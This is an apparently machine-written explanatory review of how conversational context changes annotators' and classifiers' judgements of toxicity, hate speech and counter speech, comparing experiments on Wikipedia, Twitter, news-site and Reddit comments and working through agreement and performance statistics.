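# How context changes what people and machines judge to be toxic or hateful

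## Toxicity, hate speech and context: definitions and how texts are labelled

Toxicity detection is the task of identifying comments that insult, threaten or otherwise spoil an online discussion. Platforms and researchers use human annotators, software or both for this, and usually have each comment judged on its own. Context can make a comment less hostile or more so. "Keep the hell out" reads as a hostile order on its own, but *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it harmlessly answers someone who has asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". "Found the short guy!" looks harmless on its own, but *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) shows it beneath a post by a man of average height who tells taller people to pay for a better seat, where it mocks short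 men.

The target comment is the one being judged, and the parent comment is the one it replies to. Annotators give a label without context when they see only the target comment, and a label with context when they also see the parent comment, the thread or some other part of the setting. A label change occurs when these two labels differ. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found a label change for 13 of 250 Wikipedia comments.

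### What the labels mean

Toxicity is the broadest label in common use. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* applies it to any comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Wide use of Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has spread this definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service, which will run until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while the annotation scheme for the training data required only one of the two. They also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away, and cite an experiment in which removing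 toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there.

Hate speech is language that threatens or demeans a person or group because of an identity such as ethnicity, gender or religion. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a similar working definition and notes that international human rights law has no universal one. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, note that some definitions cover only protected minorities while others cover any group, and that theorists disagree about whether the hate lies in the speaker's intention, the words or the effect on the victim. Yu and colleagues asked their annotators to mark as hate any attack on an individual or group that aims to vilify, humiliate or incite hatred. This definition does not mention identity, which helps explain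 how a joke about height could be labelled as hate.

Researchers do not agree on where to place abusive language between toxicity and hate speech. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, use the term for anything that could offend, demean or marginalize another person, from profanity to threats. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats intention as a strong component of abuse and uses "offensive language" as the wider term. Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues compared the definitions from 23 papers in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* and found heavy overlap.

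Counter speech is a reply that challenges or condemns hate expressed by someone else. Several definitions in *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) count a text as counter speech only if it responds to hate speech, so an annotator who cannot see what came before has to guess. One reply in the collection of Yu and colleagues suggests, with an obscenity, that the other person may be the problem. It reads as hate on its own, but as counter speech when shown with its parent comment, which calls women stupid and hate-filled. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) lets annotators look beyond the message to identify counter speech but bases the hate label on the tweet itself. Annotators following that rule could label this reply correctly but would still miss the joke about the short man.

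These differences matter because researchers routinely compare classifiers across datasets and pool the data. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, examined six public English datasets. One Twitter dataset counts support for a hashtag such as #BanIslam as hate speech. Another limits the term to language that expresses hatred of a group or is intended to humiliate its members, and deliberately excludes much offensive language. The researchers also ran Perspective on all six datasets, and its success at finding comments labelled as hate speech varied widely. The datasets were also collected from different websites with different search terms, so differences in definition may not explain all of the variation.

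Papers also define "toxic" differently. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) defines toxic speech as vulgar or profane text, which need not be abusive, while *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses toxicity as an umbrella term for hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. A politely worded racist remark would be toxic under the TRuST definition but not under the other. Pooling datasets hides such differences without removing them. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges sixteen datasets into two classes, hate and neutral, and counts "offensive" as hate, which it calls a simplification. The merged datasets also differ greatly in their share of hateful training examples, which is 12% in one about a US election and 59% in another called HateXplain.

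### What counts as context

Xenos and colleagues define context as any information that helps a reader understand the meaning and intention of a comment. This definition is broad enough to include the setting of a play about a murder, where an actor is applauded for lines that would be illegal elsewhere. Experiments have to use a narrower context, and most use the parent comment. The whole thread contains more information but is slow to read, and when Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing crowd-workers more of the preceding comments, the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The title of the article or video under discussion requires even less reading than the parent comment, but it identifies the topic only until the discussion drifts. Pavlopoulos and colleagues raise this objection to an Arabic dataset whose annotators saw the headline but no parent comments.

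Other context lies outside the text of the conversation. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) distinguishes the preceding messages from information about the author and their network of contacts. *Context Matters* (2025) adds the person being replied to, and *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) adds the community in which a comment appears. A slur that is an insult in one forum may be a reclaimed name in another. An accompanying image can also turn a bland caption into an attack, and the United Nations definition explicitly covers images, cartoons and memes.

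The final kind of context is background knowledge. Kiritchenko and colleagues distinguish explicit abuse, which contains slurs or obscenities, from implicit abuse, which relies on sarcasm, stereotypes or ambiguous words. They note that annotators sometimes cannot recognize implicit abuse without specific knowledge or experience. Researchers can add a parent comment to a dataset as a column, but they can include background knowledge only by choosing annotators who have it.

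### From raw comments to a trained classifier

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe in unusual detail how they built a dataset and classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia. Personal attacks are a narrower category than toxicity, but building a dataset for toxicity or hate speech involves much the same steps.

Before comments can be labelled, researchers have to choose which ones to sample. One team took a random sample of 37,611 comments from the 63 million on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. Less than 1% were attacks, too few for a classifier to learn from, so the team added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Nearly 17% of these were attacks. Many other teams search for abusive words instead. Kiritchenko and colleagues warn that keyword search finds few cases of implicit abuse. By the same logic,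 searching only the words of the target comment will miss comments that are hateful only when read with their parent comment. Yu and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting both the comments that contained a hate word and the replies to them. With any of these methods, the share of toxic comments in a dataset reflects how its makers selected them, so it is a poor guide to how common toxicity is.

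The researchers then need a question and instructions for the annotators. Wulczyn and colleagues asked whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, with separate boxes for attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party and attacks that the writer was only reporting or quoting. They tried several wordings and kept the one that produced the highest agreement on 1,000 comments. Paid annotators on a crowdsourcing website had to score at least 70% on a ten-question test, and at least ten of them judged each comment.

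When ten annotators judge a comment, their judgements have to be combined into one label. Under majority vote, a comment that seven of them call an attack is labelled an attack. Keeping the share of votes, 0.7, instead distinguishes a divisive comment from one that everybody condemns. Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers trained on shares did better than classifiers trained on majorities, even at predicting the majority's verdict. The choice of rule can greatly affect whether a comment is labelled hateful. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that Gao and Huang, in a 2017 dataset, labelled a statement as hate speech if at least one annotator did. If one person in five would call a certain comment hateful, and three people judge it independently, this rule labels it hateful with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 10% under majority vote.

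The share of annotators who call a comment toxic also gives a finer measure of context's effect. Xenos and colleagues subtract the share who call a comment toxic with context from the share who do so without it, and name the difference δ, or context sensitivity. One reply in their data accuses the previous commenter of bigotry and racism. 70% of annotators found the reply toxic without the parent comment and none did with it, so δ is 0.7. A negative δ means that a larger share of annotators found the comment toxic with context.

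The last step is to train and test a classifier. Wulczyn and colleagues split their labelled comments at random in the ratio 3:1:1. They trained the classifier on the largest part, adjusting numerical weights on short sequences of characters or words until its output came close to the annotators' labels. They used one of the smaller parts to choose between versions and the other for testing. They gave the classifier only the text of each comment, so that anyone could probe it by typing in a sentence and so that it would work outside Wikipedia.

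How such a classifier comes to ignore context is easiest to see with a repeated text. Imagine "Keep the hell out" under two parent comments, one about a film and one about a private garden. Annotators who see only the four words cannot tell the two apart, so on average they give both the same label. In symbols,

P(label | target, parent) = P(label | target).

When annotators label a target comment without seeing its parent, the parent comment provides no information about the label beyond what the target comment provides. A classifier trained on these labels therefore cannot learn to use the parent comment, even if it receives it as input. Labels made with context remove this problem, but a classifier that receives only the target comment must still give identical texts identical scores. At best, its score for a text is an average over the conversations in which the text occurs.

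Perspective has had both limitations. Xenos and colleagues note that its training labels came from annotators who did not see the parent comment, and Hartmann and colleagues note that it scores isolated text, with no information about speaker, recipient or conversation. This was typical at the time, and of ten public datasets that Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed in 2020, only three had labels from people who saw any context. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (November 2026) finds that most systems still classify single messages without the parent comment or the thread.

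### Measuring agreement and performance

Annotators can agree often and still agree little more than chance would have them do. In a small check for *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two people looked for personal attacks in 100 comments and gave the same answer on 96. Yet their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.69. The formula is

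κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

These figures would result, for example, if each annotator marked seven of 100 comments as attacks and five of those were the same. Two people who marked 7% of comments at random would agree with probability 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, because most comments are harmless and both would usually leave them unmarked. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.69.

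Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. It suits projects in which many annotators each judge a different batch of comments. Yu and colleagues count 0.6 as substantial agreement and 0.8 as nearly perfect, while Wulczyn and colleagues obtained 0.45. Figures from different studies are hard to compare, partly because Yu and colleagues reached their threshold by repeatedly discarding the annotator with the lowest estimated competence, and partly because studies use different statistics. Xenos and colleagues report 92% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.84, but they use a free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement for two categories at one half, however rare toxicity is. The two annotators above would have scored 0.92 by that formula.

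Suppose now that the final labels for those 100 comments include seven attacks, and that a classifier flags ten comments, five of them correctly. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are attacks, is 5/10, or 0.50. Recall, the share of attacks that the classifier flags, is 5/7, or 0.71. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.71 / (0.50 + 0.71) = 0.59.

The classifier makes seven mistakes, so its accuracy would be 93%. A program that flagged nothing would also be 93% accurate, but its recall would be zero, which is why researchers in this field seldom rely on accuracy.

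Precision, recall and F1 depend on the score at which a moderator flags a comment, but ROC AUC does not. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Seven attacks and 93 harmless comments make 651 pairs. If the attack has the higher score in 586 of them, ROC AUC is 0.90, whereas random scores would give about 0.50. A classifier with a high ROC AUC ranks comments well, but it can still produce many false alarms when attacks are rare.

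Each of these performance figures measures how closely a classifier's output matches the labels in the test set. If the annotators labelled "Keep the hell out" without seeing the question about the film, a classifier that did not flag the comment would score lower.

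## Experiments that show annotators the same comment with and without the conversation

Most of the evidence on how much a conversation changes people's judgements comes from four experiments on comments from different websites, published between 2020 and 2022. Researchers collected labels for the same comments with and without context. Annotators who saw the context found more toxicity on Wikipedia and slightly more hate on Reddit, but much less abuse on Twitter and less toxicity in the comments on news sites.

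| Study | Comments | Context shown | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 from Wikipedia discussion pages, chosen at random | Parent comment and title of the discussion | Two separate groups, three judgements per comment from each |
| *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* | 8,018 tweets with at least one tweet before them | The preceding tweets in the thread | One pool of workers in two rounds, three judgements per tweet in each |
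| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 comments from news sites, chosen at random | Parent comment | Five new annotators with context, the dataset's original raters without it |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments, found through hate words | Parent comment | Two separate groups, five judgements per comment |

### More toxicity on Wikipedia, less abuse on Twitter

Pavlopoulos and colleagues hired two separate groups of crowd-workers so that no one could judge a comment alone after seeing its context. The workers who saw the parent comment also had to say whether it was less toxic than the reply, more toxic or equally toxic, a question meant to stop them from skipping the parent. The researchers averaged each group's three judgements of a comment and rounded the result to toxic or non-toxic.

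The workers without context labeled 11 of the 250 comments toxic, and those with context labeled 16. Nine comments were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it. The researchers report a statistically significant increase, but it rests on just 13 changed labels. If context were equally likely to change a label in either direction, at least nine of the 13 would still change to toxic about 13% of the time.

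The same team found an effect in the same direction in a much larger comparison. The two separate groups had only 19 and 23 members and worked slowly, so for the next dataset the researchers let workers belong to both. They showed workers 10,000 comments with context and a different 10,000 without it. The workers judged 151 comments toxic with context (1.5%) and 59 without it (0.6%). A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. But no comment was labeled both with and without context, so the figures show only the net effect and not how many comments' labels would have changed.

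The share of comments judged toxic differed more between the two datasets than it did with and without context. Without context, workers called 4.4% of the comments toxic in the small set and 0.6% in the large one, a sevenfold difference, although the researchers drew both sets at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages with the same limits on length and thread depth. Adding context multiplied the toxic share by about 1.5 in the small set and 2.6 in the large one. Differences between the workers who judged each set may have affected the results more than context did.

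On Twitter, the effect was the opposite. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, three researchers in Trento took a public collection of about 100,000 tweets that an earlier team had labelled and tried to recover the conversations in August and September 2019. They could still retrieve 55% of the tweets that the earlier team had considered harmless, but only 38% of the hateful and abusive ones, because users had deleted the others or Twitter had removed them along with the accounts. The remaining sample was probably milder than the original. From it, the researchers kept the 8,018 tweets that had at least one tweet before them in the conversation.

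Native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, first judged each tweet together with the preceding ones. About three months later, the researchers offered the same tweets, without context, to the same pool of workers. Anyone who remembered a thread would have tended to repeat their earlier label, so memory should have made the two rounds more alike. But by majority vote, the workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without context and only 800 (10%) with it. At least 672 labels changed, or 8.4% of the total, and the number is higher if context also made some tweets seem abusive that had seemed harmless alone.

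Workers who saw the context found less abuse when it was longer. They labelled 12% of tweets abusive when there was one preceding tweet, 10% when there were two to five, and 6% when there were six or more. Part of this decline comes from the tweets themselves, because workers who saw no context also found less abuse deeper in a thread (20%, 18% and 14% for the same three groups). But context also had a larger relative effect in longer threads, reducing the number of abusive labels by 42% when there was one earlier tweet and by 56% when there were six or more. A longer thread may give readers more evidence that two people are on friendly terms, though the experiment did not vary the length of context for any one tweet.

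Swearing accounts for much of the change. The researchers checked every tweet against a list of profanities and calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no properties. If *a* tweets are both profane and abusive, *b* are only profane, *c* are only abusive and *d* are neither, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Phi is 1 when the profane tweets and the abusive tweets are the same tweets, and 0 when profanity and abuse are unrelated. It was 0.77 for the labels without context and 0.39 for the labels with context.

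As a rough illustration of that drop, suppose that 1,472 tweets contained a profanity, the same number that workers called abusive without context. A phi of 0.77 then implies that about 1,200 tweets were both profane and called abusive, and a phi of 0.39 implies that only about 510 were once workers could read the thread. The number of tweets called abusive without any profanity would barely change, from about 280 to about 290. Other totals between 1,200 and 2,000 profane tweets give similar results. Workers seem to have relied on swearing as a sign of abuse when they saw a tweet alone, but when they could read the conversation, they often decided that the swearing was not abusive.

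### How far the votes move on news comments

*Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021) first released Civil Comments in Context, a dataset of 10,000 comments drawn at random from Civil Comments, a public archive of about two million comments from news sites. The original raters had not seen the parent comments, so the researchers had five annotators from English-speaking countries judge each comment again with its parent. They then calculated δ, the share of annotators who call a comment toxic without context minus the share who do so with it. This measure also captures shifts of opinion too small to change the majority label.

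Of the raters who saw only the comment "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", 36.6% called it toxic. When annotators also saw the parent comment, "Oh Don you are soooo predictable", four out of five called the reply toxic. The difference is δ = 0.366 − 0.80 = −0.434. The majority label would also change from non-toxic to toxic.

That comment went against the general trend. The toxic share fell with context for 24.3% of the comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for 66.1%. When the researchers turned the shares into binary labels, only 5.3% of the comments changed label, because most of the shifts were too small to cross the threshold. For example, if one of four raters calls a comment toxic without context and none of five does with it, δ is 0.25, but the comment counts as non-toxic both times.

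Small values of δ can also arise when context changes nobody's mind. Xenos and colleagues write that ten annotators had judged each comment in the original archive. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined 1.25 million comments from the archive's reply threads and found that two thirds had only four raters. Four raters can produce shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and five can produce 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only 0 and 1 appear in both lists. For a comment with four original raters, δ therefore differs from zero whenever either group's vote is split, even by a single dissenter. The third of comments whose share moved must include many on which people simply disagreed.

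The fall in toxicity is much harder to dismiss. Yue compared the two sets of labels for 9,903 of the comments and found that the original raters had called 7.2% toxic, while the annotators who saw the parent called only 1.2% toxic. For the rate to fall by six percentage points, at least 6% of the labels must change. Xenos and colleagues report only 5.3%, so the two calculations must differ, and a likely reason is how they treat ties. Yue counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic, so a two-two split among four raters is enough. If the rule required more than half, fewer comments would be labeled toxic at the start, and fewer labels could change.

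Annotators in the earlier Wikipedia experiment found more toxicity with context, so the fall on news sites is not consistent with that result. Xenos and colleagues, some of whom had also run the Wikipedia experiment, nevertheless describe it as consistent. Their comparison also does not show that context caused the whole fall on news sites. They collected new labels with the parent comment but reused old labels without it, so the annotators and the time of the work also changed.

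Yue also asked whether toxic replies tend to follow toxic comments. In the original labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. In the labels from annotators who saw the parent comment, the ratio was 3.36. The ratio may be higher because these annotators used the toxic label sparingly. Across the whole corpus, where no rater saw a parent comment, stricter labelling alone had a similar effect: the ratio rose from 1.96 to 3.72 as the share of votes needed for a toxic label rose from 0.3 to 0.8. The higher ratio could also mean that annotators with context judged more replies in civil exchanges to be harmless but still labelled those in hostile exchanges toxic.

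### Hate and counter speech on Reddit

Yu and colleagues asked annotators to label comments as hate, counter speech or neutral. They searched Reddit with a list of 1,726 hate words, minus the ambiguous ones, and paired each comment they found with its parent and its replies. In the first phase, 375 annotators saw the parent comment, waited a moment, clicked a button to reveal the target comment and waited again before they could submit a label. The delays, which were longer for longer comments, were meant to make annotators read both comments in order. In the second phase, 299 different annotators judged the target comments alone.

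The label changed for 38.3% of the comments, by far the highest figure of the four experiments. Yu and colleagues overstate this result in their abstract, where they write that "human judgments change for most comments", although more than 60% of the labels stayed the same.

Their description of the individual changes contains a more serious mistake, which reverses the direction of change. They write that 34.2% of the comments perceived as hate, and 55.1% of those perceived as counter speech, became neutral when annotators saw the parent comment. But the percentages come from a table whose rows are the labels given with context, and each row adds up to 100. Of the comments that annotators labelled as hate when they saw the parent, 34.2% had been labelled neutral without it. Of those they labelled as counter speech with the parent, 55.1% had been labelled neutral without it and only 26.2%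 had already been labelled counter speech.

Multiplying each row by the share of comments that received its label with context (28% for hate, 23% for counter speech and 49% for neutral) gives how many comments moved between labels. The table below gives the results as approximate percentages of all comments.

| | Hate without context | Counter speech without context | Neutral without context | Total with context |
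|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with context | 16% | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| Counter speech with context | 4% | 6% | 13% | 23% |
| Neutral with context | 5% | 4% | 40% | 49% |
| Total without context | 25% | 12% | 63% | 100% |

The cells where the two labels differ add up to 38%, which matches the reported figure and supports this reading of the rows. The share of counter speech rose most with context, from 12% to 23%. Hate rose only from 25% to 28%, because about 12% of all comments were labelled hate only with context and about 9% only without it.

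The third label also makes the 38% figure hard to compare with the results of other experiments. A comment that moves from neutral to counter speech counts as a change here, but an experiment in which annotators judged only whether comments were toxic would probably have recorded no change. Counting only moves into or out of the hate category lowers the figure to about 21%. That share, from a collection the researchers had assembled around hate words, is still four times the share of labels that changed on Wikipedia or on news sites.

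Another Reddit experiment, reported in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023), used the post that opened the discussion as context instead of the parent comment. The researchers collected 1,500 comments that moderators had removed from popular forums, each a direct reply to a post with a title and an image. Some annotators saw only the comment, and others also saw the title and image. The researchers recruited annotators by gender, age or political orientation, and had 500 comments judged for each of these comparisons. Moderators may remove a comment merely for being off topic, so not every comment was toxic, and the researchers expected much of the harm to be subtle.

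Annotators who saw the post first judged a higher proportion of these samples toxic, but they were judging the whole sample, including the title and picture, while the others saw and judged only the comment. Annotators with context could therefore label a sample toxic when a mild comment appeared beneath a vicious meme. Madhyastha and colleagues then asked whether the comment, the context or both were toxic, but the overall proportion mixes the effect of reading a comment in context with the toxicity of the context itself.

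### How the conversation changes a reading

The examples that researchers print show what an annotator learns from a conversation. Researchers choose them because they are clear, so they don't show how often each kind occurs.

Sometimes the conversation shows that two people are joking. In one exchange from *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, a Twitter user promises to stop using a crude word for women sometime next week, and uses it again in the same tweet. Someone replies that this is a good plan because women hate the word, and uses it too. The reply looks like an attack on women when read alone but like teasing between friends when read after the first tweet, although a woman who read both might still object. In a second exchange, someone dreads phoning a person who has ignored an email, and rehearses an opening line full of obscenities. The reply, equally obscene, says that the speaker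 is hanging up. Readers need the first tweet to know that the reply plays the part of the person being called.

Irony also depends on context, which can make an ironic comment seem either more or less toxic. One tweet calls "those damn victims" the worst and mimes a shaking fist. It replies to a tweet reporting that a university trustee was running out of sympathy for the victims in a sexual abuse case. The earlier tweet makes the reply seem less toxic by showing that its target is the trustee. *HICC* (Schmid, von Däniken and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite effect in a German thread on X. A post quotes research which found that wider roads attract more traffic, and a reply calls the Greens and others brainless. The target comment then asks, "A green study?" Annotators who had read the thread labelled the question as toxic because they took it for a sneer at a political group. They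 never judged it alone, so their label can't be compared with one given without context. Automatic moderation tools that received only the question gave it an average score of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A comment can also be hateful because of what it agrees with. Yu and colleagues quote the reply "A brick is more effective", which contains no slur or insult and doesn't mention a person. Their annotators labeled it neutral when they saw it alone, but hateful when they also saw the parent comment, which proposes hitting a woman in the face with a chair, since the reply accepts the violence and suggests a better weapon. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found something similar on Wikipedia, where workers judged a reply that includes the slogan "Pigs Are People Too" to be toxic only when they saw that it answered a question about a user who might be a lesbian.

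Without context, annotators can also miss opposition to hate. One Reddit comment expressed sympathy for "the poor mail carrier in that neighborhood". Annotators considered it neutral until they learned that the previous writer wanted to defecate in a woman's mailbox, and then labelled it counter speech. They also changed the label of "You're a sick person" from hate to counter speech once they saw that it answered a sneer about incest pornography. Harsh language is common in both hate and counter speech. Of the Reddit comments that themselves contained a hate word, annotators with context labelled 45% as hate and 19% as counter speech. Profanity in the parent comment made the reply more likely to be counter speech than hate, while profanity in the reply made hate more likely.

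Rebukes on news sites also follow this pattern. In another batch of comments that Xenos and colleagues had labelled with and without the conversation, one writer explains a court's procedure and advises "Rex" to find out some facts before calling someone else ignorant. Of the annotators who saw only this comment, 80% found it toxic, compared with 20% of those who could see that Rex had just apologised, sarcastically, for the other person's ignorance. Annotators seem to have been more forgiving when they could see that the writer had not started the quarrel.

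In other cases, the words that look toxic refer to what the conversation is about. A writer in the same batch asks whether a post is implying that a judge is gay, and says that they do not understand it. Without the parent comment, 83.3% of raters called this toxic, but only 20% did with it, because the parent comment makes a lewd insinuation about judges and the writer is asking what it means. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give a similar example from Wikipedia, where an editor worries that a flame above a gay pride emblem might be misinterpreted. The reply asks what misinterpretation the editor means and suggests two, one of them about burning gay people. Workers who saw only the reply labelled it toxic, while those who also saw the editor's comment did not.

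Context can instead make an argument in measured language seem more toxic. One long comment in the batch cites the Oxford English Dictionary and American legal history to argue that marriage has always meant a man and a woman. No annotator found it toxic on its own, but three in five did when they saw the parent comment, which had argued that same-sex couples were being denied a fundamental right.

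## What the annotation experiments can and cannot show

Labels given with and without the conversation differed for about 5% of comments on Wikipedia and on news sites, 13% on Twitter and 38% on Reddit. On Wikipedia, people who could read the conversation found more toxicity than people who could not, while on Twitter they found much less. Much of the disagreement between these results arises because the samples contained very different amounts of toxicity, the annotators had different labels to choose from, and some experiments changed the annotators along with the context.

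The Twitter figure comes from a reanalysis by Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021). *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* compared the two published labels of each tweet and found that they differed for 1,070 tweets. The paper gives the share as 12%, but 1,070 of 8,018 is 13%. There were 672 fewer abusive tweets with context, so about 871 tweets must have lost the abusive label and 199 gained it.

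### Small changes to a rare class

The 5% change is small because it is a share of all comments, and nearly all comments are harmless whether or not anyone reads the conversation. In the experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, workers called 11 Wikipedia comments toxic without context and 16 toxic with it, but only seven comments were in both sets. A dataset labelled without context would therefore miss nine of the 16 comments that readers of the conversation call toxic. Of the 20 comments that at least one group called toxic, 13 (65%) changed label.

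Those numbers are very small, and a 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from 43% to 82%. The much larger set of tweets gives almost the same result. A majority of workers called 1,671 tweets abusive at least once and 601 both times, so 64% of the 1,671 changed label. For hate on Reddit, the shares that Yu and colleagues report imply 57%.

| | Wikipedia | Twitter | Reddit (hate or not) |
|---|---|---|---|
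| Toxic without context | 11 of 250 (4%) | 1,472 of 8,018 (18%) | 25% |
| Of these, lost the label with context | 4 (36%) | 871 (59%) | 36% |
| Of the rest, gained the label with context | 9 (4%) | 199 (3%) | 16% |
| Changed labels as a share of all comments | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| Changed labels as a share of comments toxic at least once | 65% | 64% | 57% |

The overall rate of change thus depends heavily on how much toxicity a sample contains. On Wikipedia, 8% of the comments were toxic in at least one condition, compared with 21% on Twitter and 37% on Reddit, and the rate of change rose almost in proportion. Researchers largely determined those shares when they chose their samples. The Wikipedia comments were selected at random. The 8,018 tweets came from a collection rich in abuse, and its original annotators had labeled 24% of these tweets hateful or abusive. The Reddit comments either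 contained a hate word or replied to a comment that did. The rate of change on Reddit is 21% if only moves into and out of hate count, and 38% if all moves between the three Reddit labels do.

### Why context seemed to work in opposite directions

On Wikipedia, 11 comments had a toxic label they could lose and 239 could gain one, so even a small rate of gains could produce more gains than a large rate of losses would produce losses. On Twitter, 1,472 tweets had a label they could lose.

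Gains were about equally common on both sites, at 3.8% of the apparently harmless comments on Wikipedia and 3.0% on Twitter. At the Twitter rates, the Wikipedia sample would have had about seven gains and between six and seven losses, leaving the number of toxic comments nearly unchanged. Chance could easily explain the difference between those figures and the actual nine gains and four losses. People may therefore have used context in much the same way on both sites, even though the totals moved in opposite directions.

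The platform and the length of the context may still matter. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* calls the opposite result on Wikipedia surprising, and notes that workers in that study saw only one earlier comment and the discussion title. Workers on Twitter could read the whole preceding thread, and context reduced abusive labels most in the longest threads. The paper also cites earlier findings that people who know each other well often swear without meaning offence. Such swearing may be less common on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue about articles.

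Reddit differs in the other direction, where 16% of the comments that did not look hateful alone were judged hateful with context. Yu and colleagues deliberately collected replies to comments that contained hate words, so a bland reply was much more likely to express agreement with something hateful.

The news comments do not fit this explanation. The toxic share fell from 7.2% to 1.2% when annotators saw the context. At least five in six of the toxic comments therefore lost their label, and at most 1.3% of the others gained one. Neither figure is close to those from Wikipedia or Twitter. The annotators who saw the context seem to have been far more reluctant to call anything toxic, but they were also different people from the original raters, so we cannot tell whether the context or the change of annotators caused the drop.

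Some later papers make the evidence harder to follow by misstating what earlier ones found. Xenos and colleagues, who found less toxicity with context, wrote that the Wikipedia experiment had too, when it had found more. In *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech*, Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) report the rise on Wikipedia correctly but write that Xenos and colleagues had found a rise too. They call the question of direction mostly answered and leave out the Twitter experiment, the clearest evidence against that answer. Both errors made the earlier work agree with what the researchers themselves had found or expected to find. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) gives the direction on Wikipedia correctly and describes the Wikipedia and Twitter results as contrasting.

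### How many labels would have changed anyway

Two groups of people will label some comments differently even if both see exactly the same text. Suppose that each annotator has a 20% chance of calling a certain comment toxic, with or without its parent, so that context has no effect at all. Ten people judge the comment alone and five judge it with its parent, which are the numbers that Xenos and colleagues give for their experiment. Context sensitivity, δ, is zero only if the toxic shares in the two groups match exactly, as when nobody in either group votes toxic, or two of the ten and one of the five do:

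P(δ = 0) = 0.107 × 0.328 + 0.302 × 0.410 + 0.088 × 0.205 + … ≈ 0.18.

Each product multiplies the chance of a given number of toxic votes among the ten raters by the chance of the matching number among the five. So δ would differ from zero for about 82% of such comments, and for 87% if there were four original raters, the usual number in the archive.

Most comments divide people less than that. Yue compared single raters' judgments of comments on the news sites with the majority judgment of the other raters for the same comment. When the majority saw nothing toxic, a single rater still did in 6% of comments that did not contain the word "you" and in 10% of those that used it at least four times. If every news comment had a 5% chance of a toxic vote from each annotator in both conditions, then having four raters in one condition and five in the other would produce a non-zero δ for 37% of the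 comments, compared with the 34% that Xenos and colleagues observed.

This comparison is rough because real comments vary in how toxic they are, but it shows that chance alone could produce as many non-zero values as the real data contain. Chance would, however, split those values almost evenly between positive and negative. In this example δ is positive for 18% of comments and negative for 19%, whereas in the real data the toxic share fell for 24% and rose for 10%. Something other than chance lowered the toxic share, either the parent comments or the change of annotators.

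Majority labels vary less than vote shares, but chance still affects them. If workers were evenly divided on 26 of the 250 Wikipedia comments and everyone considered the other 224 harmless, two groups of three workers would each label about 13 comments toxic by majority vote. They would agree on six or seven of the toxic comments, and about 13 labels would differ. In the real experiment, the two groups labeled 11 and 16 comments toxic, with seven in common, so 13 labels differed.

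This example assumes more disagreement than there probably was. It implies a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.47, while the workers on the larger Wikipedia dataset reached 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. Some of the 13 changes were probably due to chance and the rest to context. To find out how many were due to chance, the researchers would have needed a second group to label the same comments without context.

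For the tweets, something close to such a group exists. Before the experiment, a different team's annotators had judged the same 8,018 tweets without context and called 1,931 of them hateful or abusive. The new workers without context called 1,472 abusive, or 459 fewer. Neither group saw the conversations, yet the total changed two thirds as much as it did when workers could read the thread. The teams used different workers and instructions, so the gap does not measure chance alone, but it is a reason for caution when comparing new labels with old ones, as the news site comparison does.

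### One reader's verdict on the changed tweets

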